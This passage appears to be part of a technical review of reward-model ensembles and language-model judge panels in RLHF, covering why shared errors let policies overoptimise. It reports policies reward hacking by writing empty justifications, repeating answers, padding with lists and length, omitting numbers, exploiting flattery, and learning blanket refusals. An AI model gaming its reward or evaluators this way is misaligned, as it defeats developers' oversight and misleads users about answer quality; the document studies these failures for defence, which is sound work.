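Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and made the ensemble members differ more. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. This let them compare fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members all come from one pretrained model, with pretraining ensembles, whose five members each come from a different one.

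On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed about equally well. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with people about which summary of a Reddit post was better 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. Their choices differed more when each picked the best of 64 summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs.

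Other reward models can also show how much a model overrates the outputs it picks. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.2 points higher than a random summary. The gap was 89% as large in scores from models that shared its pretraining run, and 76% as large in scores from models that didn't. Checking against a model from the same run would therefore have revealed less than half as much overrating as checking against one from another run (11% of the gap, compared with 24%).

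Both kinds of ensemble selected better answers than single models did, and pretraining ensembles selected the best. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles here use the mean.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
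| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant answers, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant answers, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it was used to check, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the outputs chosen with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also rated outputs chosen with single models significantly worse than those chosen with ensembles. The advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ensembles was significant for the summaries but not for the assistant's answers.

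The gap widened under reinforcement learning. On Reddit summaries, with reward models of 770 million parameters, cutting the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 allowed more optimisation. The score from the larger model then fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for a fine-tuning ensemble, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for a pretraining ensemble. With the smallest reward models, even the pretraining ensemble's score fell, from −0.34 to −0.82.

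PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is, so results that rely on such an evaluator call for caution.

### Faults that every member had

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies actually wrote. They found five habits that the pretraining ensembles did nothing to prevent.

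In the preference data, about 8% of the answers were lists, among both the answers people preferred and those they rejected. After training, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists, both when it was trained with the ensemble and when it was trained with each of three of the ensemble's five members alone.

Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training increased both length and copying far beyond anything in the data.

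Another task rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source document, and the summaries got shorter and left out numbers. A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong, but it is less useful. All the reward models favoured these summaries, and ensembles of either kind brought little improvement.

A penalty for disagreement cannot catch these habits, because the members didn't disagree about them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for close calls but poorly for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation pushes the policy towards such answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later explained this herding with their theorem.

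### Which combining rule worked best?

Coste and colleagues' results favoured the conservative rules, but Eisenstein and colleagues found little to choose between them. These are the win rates for best-of-64 Reddit summaries with pretraining ensembles:

| Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 72.1 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
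| 770 million | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| 3 billion | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 |

The conservative rules did slightly better only with the smallest models. Coste and colleagues used even smaller reward models and found that the conservative rules mattered most when the labels were noisy. Both results fit the idea that conservative rules help when individual reward models are unreliable and waste information otherwise.

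The minimum also depends on arbitrary constants in the models' scores. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a model's scores for the same question, so adding a constant to all of them fits the comparisons equally well. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them 0 and 2. B has the higher minimum, 2 against 0. If the second model's scores were instead 10 and 12, which are equally valid, A would have the higher minimum, 5 against 4. B has the higher mean in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

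The most careful comparison of rules is the August 2026 audit by Afrin and Shihab. They tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models, from single models to the full five, and averaged the results for each panel size. Otherwise, a panel of four might beat a single model only because it included a better one. Three of the models were built on the language model DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Every panel chose from the same 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and an exact check determined which answers were correct.

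The full panel overstated the winning answer's score by 0.107 less than a single judge did (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). It raised the share of questions on which the chosen answer was correct by only 0.028 (0.003 to 0.058), or 12 correct choices instead of 8 or 9 on the 120 test questions. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 of the questions, so the panel still chose a wrong answer on most of the questions where a correct one was available.

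The earlier calculation with normal errors showed the same kind of imbalance. A panel's score estimates the winner's quality more accurately, even when the panel picks much the same winner.

None of the five alternatives to the plain mean was significantly better or worse at choosing correct answers. The alternatives were using the judge that had done best on separate data, taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, weighting judges by how their errors vary together, and using CARE, which tries to model the influences the judges share. The best of them chose correctly on 13 questions, one more than the mean did. The rules differed more in overstatement. Using the best single judge increased overstatement by 0.104 compared with the mean, and only the error-based weights did no worse than the mean.

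However, the audit covers only one type of task and one small generator, a 360-million-parameter model that answered correctly 3% of the time. With so few correct answers to find, a modest difference between rules could easily go unnoticed. A stronger generator would also produce more persuasive wrong answers, which might change the ranking of the rules.

An older audit by Afrin and Shihab gives an idea of how much the judges' errors overlapped. It covered four of the same five judges, including two of the DeBERTa models, and found that together they were worth only about 1.5 independent judges. By the formula for the effective number of signals, that implies an average correlation of a little over 0.5. The true overlap may be smaller, because the audit measured errors against another reward model, and noise in that model inflates the correlation.

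### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models scores every answer five times. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid this by averaging the models' parameters to make one model, which takes no more computation to run than any of its members. The members start from the same pretrained model and differ in training settings such as the learning rate. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which compared WARM with other remedies for reward hacking, reports that Ramé and colleagues recommend averaging six models.

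WARM shares the main weakness of other ensembles. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that none of three robust reward models, WARM, InfoRM and RRM, could stop training from amplifying an unwanted bias. Under PPO, the share of biased responses reached 100% fastest with WARM. WARM also led to the best answers as measured by win rate, which was above 0.9, compared with 0.64 for InfoRM and 0.70 for RRM. Averaging seems to have given the policy a clearer target, which included the bias. Under best-of-K selection, bias and win rate rose almost identically for all the reward models, because all of them preferred the biased responses.

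Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merged parts of a single model instead. They copied some of its layers into eight "experts", trained these on human preferences so that each one specialised, and combined them into one ordinary reward model by a weighted average. They compared the result with a four-member ensemble and with WARM, using a 1.1-billion-parameter language model and PPO.

Policies trained with the best version of the merged model did somewhat better than those trained with the ensemble. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the merged model's policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. Against the policy trained on the ensemble's minimum, it won 28.3% and lost 11.5%, which suggests the mean was again the better rule. A policy trained with another version of the merged model, which used fewer experts at a time during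 training, did worse than the mean's policy, winning 11.8% of comparisons and losing 17.1%.

Overoptimisation still occurred with merging. The gold score fell after its peak, but stayed well above that of an ordinary reward model. However, the ordinary model was a weak baseline. On one test of helpfulness, it agreed with human preferences only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the ensemble's mean agreed 55.0% of the time. Large improvements over such a weak model may not carry over to better ones.

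### Panels of language-model judges

A developer can also ask general language models whether an answer is good, without using preference data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (January 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics this way. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. The evaluator was the current version of the model being trained.

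At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching that of a model trained with the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer over and over.

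They then added three frozen evaluators from other developers: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities. This made the reward curve noticeably smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training, as before. The model again learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Because the panel averaged logarithms, it in effect used the product rule. An answer that three evaluators rate 90% likely to be correct and the fourth rates only 1% likely ranks below one that all four rate 50% likely. One very low score could therefore push an answer down the ranking, but the rule still failed because such scores were too rare.

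Including the true answer in the evaluator's prompt worked better than adding evaluators. When 10% of the evaluation prompts included it, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithm may partly explain why so few of these prompts were enough, since it allows a very large penalty when an evaluator is certain an answer is wrong.

The experiment used one small model and one type of problem, and stronger evaluators might have noticed that the justifications were empty. But Yue and Vance found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026) that larger models also share blind spots. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. The judges were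 language models from five developers, with 8 to 13 billion parameters.

A lenient judge accepts so many wrong answers that the model never learns to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. The strict judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only 12 of this kind that the model had answered correctly before training. A majority vote of all five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of those 12 correct answers.

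On new questions outside the 12, the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had given correctly before. Training on one strict judge had led to refusal rates between 53% and 98%, so the vote offered no real protection. Strictness explains only part of the refusals. When Yue and Vance used the correct answers as the judge and added enough random rejections to make the models abstain equally often, the refusal rates were 19% and 50%.

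The vote failed because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. In a comparison of four of them, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

Training also made the shared error worse. The 8-billion-parameter model declined to give 62–95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The judges had only been more doubtful about former states than about other countries, but the model learned to avoid almost the whole category. The algebra of shared error treats each answer separately, so it does not capture this effect. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal it either, because the model abstained less on other questions.

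### Difference, noise or more training?

Ensembles usually improve on a single reward model. This may be because the members learned different things, because averaging removes random noise, or because five training runs use more computation than one.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between five small reward models and one bigger model with fewer parameters than the five combined. On Reddit summaries, one model of 770 million parameters had a win rate of 79.2%, against 72.1% for a pretraining ensemble of five models with 220 million each. One model of 3 billion parameters scored 85.3%, against 85.0% for five with 770 million each. On the assistant's answers, the single model did slightly better in the smaller comparison (75.9% to 75.2%) and worse in the larger one (77.9% to 79.2%). More computation alone therefore does not explain the differences in win rate,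 and a developer may gain as much from a bigger reward model as from an ensemble. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the individual models were larger or had more data, so the benefits add up.

Adding more members also soon brings little improvement. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, performance improved noticeably from three members to four but usually hardly changed from four to five, although the fifth required as much extra training as the fourth. Fu and Xue's merged model took about two hours to train and the ensemble about four, yet the best version of the merged model produced better policies than the ensemble.

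Noise reduction explains more of the benefit. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-K tests, the benefit was more than twice as large with noisy labels as with clean ones. All five models were trained on the same flipped labels but evidently fitted them differently, because their scores disagreed much more from the start than those of models trained on clean labels. Averaging could remove some of that accidental variation. But Rentschler and Roberts's panel also gave a smoother reward, and this did nothing to prevent the collapse.

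The best evidence that differences between members help an ensemble comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who compared two kinds of ensemble. For Reddit summaries and the largest reward models, combining five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model raised the win rate by 2.0 points over a single reward model. Starting from five separately pretrained models raised it by another 2.7 points. The pretraining ensemble used five times as much pretraining in total, but none of its members was better trained than a member of the fine-tuning ensemble, so the extra pretraining could help only by making the members' errors less alike.

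Even these members had the same architecture, learned from samples of the same collection of web text, and were trained as reward models on the same human comparisons. Changing the random seed of pretraining does not affect any of this, so the five shared faults are not surprising.

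## How independent can the signals be made?

A developer who wants signals with less in common than those from repeated training runs can use judges from different companies. They can also combine measures that work in quite different ways, such as a reward model and a program that runs the code.

### Judges from different companies

Nine language models from seven companies can be worth about two independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave the models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. People may disagree, for example, about whether "A woman is walking two dogs" implies "A woman is outdoors".

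The nine models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by the formula for the effective number of signals. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the mistakes on those pairs, although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

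Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks, with 1,000 items each.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Comparing sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
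| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last task is the closest to a reward model's job, and it gave the lowest effective number.

The best single judge is a demanding comparison, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. On the first task, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the vote was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. A panel like this reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge, but it does little about mistakes the judges share.

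Choosing models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. On the first task, the error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most alike at 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. The more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes that were stable enough to rely on closed about a tenth of the gap between the actual vote and the expected one on AlphaNLI, and less on the other tasks.

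Some of the correlation may come from how the test defines a correct answer. If most of the hundred people misread a pair of sentences and all nine models read it properly, the test counts these as nine shared errors. But this can't be the main explanation, because RewardBench has fixed correct answers. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

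The four reward models that Afrin and Shihab found equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones fit the same pattern. The two built on DeBERTa counted as 1.1 to 1.2 independent models. Adding one based on Gemma and another based on Mistral raised the effective number by only about 0.4.

### Do more capable models err more alike?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Across another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

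More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. The researchers' regression for the set of 71 models predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the prediction rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. In the larger set, a shared company or a shared architecture adds 7 or 8 points.

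Brand names are therefore a poor guide to independence. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time just because both are usually right, so the measure asks how far they agree beyond that:

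similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so we would expect them to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

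Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the questions better models still miss are harder and have more tempting wrong answers. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend, though, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

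Kohli's panel gave a similar result. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies left a panel worth 1.93 independent judges, which is less than the original panel of nine was worth, and the average correlation between judges was higher. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Judges also give higher scores to models that are similar to them. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another without an answer key, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). For all nine judges tested, scores rose with similarity even after the researchers controlled for accuracy,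 with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A policy trained on such a judge would be rewarded for the errors they share.

Differences between models can be useful in training too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. Before training, the larger models had an average accuracy of 75.1%, 4.1 points below the smaller ones. Training raised it by 7.4 points, with the largest gains on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes.

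### When every model is wrong

A rule that requires every signal to be positive fails when all of them are falsely positive at once. Correlations between pairs of signals aren't enough to calculate how often this happens.

Even when every pair of judges has uncorrelated errors, all three may fail together often or never. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all items. In one case, all three are wrong on 25% of items, and exactly one is wrong on the rest, each judge equally often. In another, exactly two are wrong on 75% of items, each pair equally often, and none is wrong on the rest. The errors of any two judges are uncorrelated in both cases.

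Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models, then measured joint failure directly. The paper tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics questions. All 67 models were wrong on 17 questions (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%.

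No method that selects one of the models' answers can get those 17 questions right, so the highest accuracy such a method can reach is 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Because there are so few cases, the true rate at which all the models fail together could be from about 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models.

How often all the models fail together depends on the form of the question. When Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and had a panel of models grade the written answers. All the models failed on 10 of the 79. When there are options to choose from, a large group of models will usually include one that guesses correctly. Reward models mostly score open-ended answers, so the written version is the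 better guide for them. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, graded by running the code, and all 18 failed on five of them.

These models were answering questions, but joint failure could be less common among models judging answers, because a model that can't solve a problem may still detect that someone else's solution is wrong.

A majority vote among models can be wrong even when one of them has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so that answer often won the vote.

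Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On the harder of two tests, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when the models were about equally good, combining three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best model. A developer therefore needs judges that are similarly accurate but make different errors, and the studies by Kim and Goel suggest that such judges get harder to find as models improve.

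### Signals of different kinds

A less accurate signal can still be worth adding if its errors have different causes from those of the other signals. Suppose three reward models each have an error variance of 1, and any two have an error correlation of 0.5. Their average has an error variance of 0.67. Adding a fourth reward model of the same kind lowers this to 0.63. Adding a human rating with twice the error variance but unrelated errors lowers it to 0.50, even if the developer weights all four signals equally. Averaging more reward models of the original kind could never bring the variance below 0.50, however many were added.

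The difficulty is finding signals whose errors really are unrelated. Signals that look different can have sources of error in common.

| Signal | How it can go wrong | Where it may share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Its tests cover only part of the task | With other checkers that use the same tests |
| Rubric scored by a language model | The model misjudges an answer, or the rubric leaves something out | With other language-model judges |
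| Preference model | It learns the labellers' mistakes, or misjudges unfamiliar answers | With human raters and models trained on similar comparisons |
| Length or style penalty | It penalises a long answer that needed the space | With any signal that favours short or cautious answers |
| Human spot check | The rater lacks time or expertise | With preference models trained on people's choices |

A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as "cites a source" or "answers the question asked". If one language model scores all ten criteria in a rubric, a confident tone could raise every score, so the criteria may not provide ten independent signals. Human spot checks have a similar weakness when the checkers resemble the people whose judgments trained the preference model. Both may give a high rating to an answer that sounds expert but is wrong.

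An exact checker is arguably the most independent signal, because tone can't affect whether a number matches the correct answer. It can still be incomplete. If a program has to sort any list and the checker tries only three lists, a policy could learn to print the three expected results. Even so, a few prompts containing the true answer did more to keep Rentschler and Roberts's training stable than three extra language-model judges did.

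People seem to be more independent of each other than language models are. On the three tasks with labels from a hundred people, Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. But this comparison favours people because the most common human answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people made would not count as an error. The result shows that individual raters' slips tend to differ, which is a good reason to average several raters, but it does not show that people share few misconceptions.

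Developers can also make a composite reward, such as a weighted sum of signals, harder to exploit through a single signal by not rewarding any signal beyond a threshold. In the earlier example, an answer that scored 4, 4 and 14 beat an honest answer that scored 7 on all three signals. If no signal can contribute more than 8 points, the first answer's total falls from 22 to 16, below the honest answer's 21. Moskovitz and colleagues studied composite rewards with thresholds in 2023.

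A threshold works best at the point where a higher score stops meaning higher quality. If it is too low, the policy has no reason to make real improvements, and if it is too high, it leaves room for gaming. The developer can't find that point from the signals alone and needs an outside measure of quality. The right threshold may also change when the developer adds another signal, because training for one score can raise a related one.

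A developer can also make one signal a condition for another. Li and colleagues, for example, rewarded short answers only if an exact check had found them correct. The condition is only as reliable as the signal it depends on. If a language model decides which answers are correct, a policy that fools that model will also earn the reward for brevity.

### Preparing for the worst reward

All these arrangements need extra signals. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a single proxy instead. Its method considers the true rewards that would be consistent with that proxy and trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

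The developer assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the starting policy's behaviour. If both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that behaviour, then

true reward = r × p + √(1 − r²) × n

where p is the proxy score and n is everything in the true reward that the proxy misses. The proxy contains no information about n, so the method assumes that n is as unfavourable to the new policy as it can be. With E[p] for the new policy's average proxy score, this gives

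worst-case gain = r × E[p] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[p]²)

The χ² term (chi-squared divergence) measures how much the policy's behaviour has changed. It is the average of (p/q − 1)² over the starting policy's behaviour, where p is how often the new policy does something and q is how often the starting policy did it.

Suppose r is 0.4 and training raises the average proxy score by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the smallest value that allows such a rise, the true reward must improve by at least 0.4. If χ² is 2, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.52. With a better proxy, the policy can change more before the true reward might fall. If r were 0.9 and χ² were 2, the true reward would still rise by at least 0.46.

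This penalty is much harsher than the KL penalty on behaviour that was very rare under the starting policy. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised the frequency of some wildly overrated answers from one in a billion to one in a thousand, at a KL divergence of only 0.014. The χ² divergence for the same change is about 1,000. The correlation gives no information about behaviour that the starting policy never showed, so the worst case there has no limit.

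Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks and compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for changes in behaviour. The table shows the average true reward, which was not available to either method during training. Higher is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Starting policy | ORPO | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
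| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple simulation | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model training | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The new method improved on the starting policy in every task, including the pandemic task, where the proxy left out political costs and ORPO did worse than the starting policy. But the new method's caution left it with a lower true reward than ORPO in three of the five tasks, including language model training.

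The new method's advantage was in worst-case reward, where it did better than ORPO on all five tasks. Some advantage was to be expected, because the method maximises that quantity. On the language model task, the worst case improved from −1.84 to −0.10. A negative figure means that improvement over the starting policy still isn't guaranteed, and the new method's figures were negative on all five tasks. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features achieved positive figures on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but the guarantee holds only if the developer listed the right features.

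For the language model task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one supplied the true reward. Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble of reward models, which raised the proxy score more than ORPO or the new method did but raised the true reward least, to 16.12.

The developer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward. On the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 gave true rewards between 6.7 and 8.2. At 0.1, and at 0.7 or above, the true reward was about 1 or less, compared with 5.96 for the starting policy. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value. They also suggest first building a better proxy with other methods, so a developer could combine several signals and then apply the worst-case method to the combined proxy.

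### How an extra signal can make things worse

An extra signal can be too inaccurate to help. In the example of three similar reward models, adding a signal with unrelated errors makes the plain average less accurate if the new signal's error variance is above about 4.7. Kohli found a similar effect in a real panel of nine model judges, where removing any one of six made the majority vote more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro improved it by 1.3 points, though Gemini was not the least accurate judge. Its errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, so its vote mostly reinforced their mistakes.

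A signal can also be accurate on ordinary answers but easy to exploit. Suppose two judges score a policy's answers, and both give 1 extra point for a real improvement and nothing for flattery. The developer adds a third judge that also gives 1 extra point for a real improvement, but gives 6 for a flattering opening sentence. A real improvement now raises the average score by 1 point, while flattery raises it by 2. The third judge might have looked excellent in a test on answers without flattery.

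Taking the minimum of the three scores would prevent this, because flattery leaves the other two unchanged. But the minimum can favour a worse answer when signals conflict. Suppose a medical question needs a long answer, and the developer scores answers for completeness and brevity. A full answer gets 9 for completeness and 3 for brevity, while a vague answer of middling length gets 5 for both. The minimum ranks the vague answer higher, 5 to 3, much as a diverse-approval score can favour an article that gives neither party anything to reject. A plain average would rank the full answer higher, 6 to 5.

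Conflicts like this are hard to avoid with length and style penalties, because the right length depends on the question. A developer can reduce them by applying the penalty only to answers much longer than necessary, or by using it to choose between otherwise equally good answers.

### Testing the signals on optimised answers

The practical test of a set of signals is to compare their errors with an external anchor, using answers produced by optimisation. Ordinary answers aren't enough, because a shared bias may not be obvious in them. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared a bias towards lists that became obvious only after training.

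A developer could collect answers from several stages of training, or the winners of best-of-K selection for several values of K, and score each one with every signal and with the anchor. The most important results are how often all the signals overrate the same answer, which pairwise correlations can't show, and whether adding a signal raises the anchor's score for the answers that the whole set selects. If the new signal raises only the combined score, it hasn't improved the answers.

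Detecting rare failures requires large samples. Chen found no joint failures on the 130 multiple-choice science questions, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A search can exploit a flaw that rare. If 3% of a policy's answers fooled every signal, a set of 32 independently generated answers would have a 62% chance of containing at least one that did.

The anchor also has to be good, and many tasks have no obvious candidate. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models as anchors, one that used Llama-3-8B and one that used Mistral-7B. Both scored eight answers that a small language model gave to each question. Their rankings had a modest positive correlation on school mathematics and a negative correlation on open-ended questions.

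The math answers could be checked exactly. On problems where at least one of the eight answers was correct, the Llama-based anchor ranked a correct one first 73% of the time and the Mistral-based anchor 66% of the time. An ensemble of DeBERTa reward models, which such an anchor might be used to check, did so 62% of the time. The anchors were only slightly more accurate than the ensemble, so treating either one as the truth would have counted many of the anchor's own mistakes as the ensemble's.

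The ensemble also looked worse under one anchor than the other. On open-ended questions, the answers it selected scored an average of 4.0 points below the best available answer by one anchor's scores and 7.3 points below by the other's. Differences in the anchors' scales may explain some of this gap, but they can't explain the negative correlation.

An exact checker doesn't always solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab also tried programming tasks, where running the tests should have provided a reliable reference. But the small language model failed every set of tests, so the checker gave all the model's answers the same result and couldn't show which signals were better at choosing between them.

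## What happens when approval across groups is the training reward?

Since 2022, several research teams have combined the two practices by scoring a language model's text on approval from people with different views. People can't vote on every draft a model writes, so a reward model usually predicts how each person or group would respond. Developers then keep the draft with the highest predicted approval or train the language model to write more like it.

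### Predicting each person's agreement

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in small groups to discuss questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote a short opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 candidate statements for the group from these opinions. A single reward model then took one person's opinion and one candidate at a time and predicted how strongly that person would agree.

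To combine the predictions u₁ to uₙ for a group of n people, the researchers used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

welfare = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

α sets how much the least satisfied people count. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. At α = 1 the geometric mean replaces the formula, and it ranks statements in the same order as the product rule in Polis. Suppose four people's predicted agreement is 6, 6, 6 and 2 for one statement and 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another. The mean is higher for the first statement (5 vs. 4.75), but the geometric mean is higher for the second (4.73 vs. 4.56), as is the minimum (4 vs. 2).

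Most of the tests used the mean, which can override a dissenter. In one group, three of the four people opposed a ban on smoking at home. The selected statement was also against the ban, and the fourth person somewhat disagreed with the statement.

Selection did help, however. On questions that had divided the group, the system produced a statement everyone at least somewhat agreed with 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the same language model without the selection step. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although the people who wrote those opinions weren't trying to find a consensus.

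The choice of formula made no reliable difference. In the only statistically significant comparison, statements chosen using the mean did better with the most dissatisfied person than those chosen using the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the mean already favours statements that dissenters can accept.

The reward model's training may also have contributed. The model learned only from comparisons between statements that the same person had rated, so each person's predicted scores could be off by a constant. As in ensembles of reward models, these offsets can distort the minimum score across people but don't change which statement has the highest mean.

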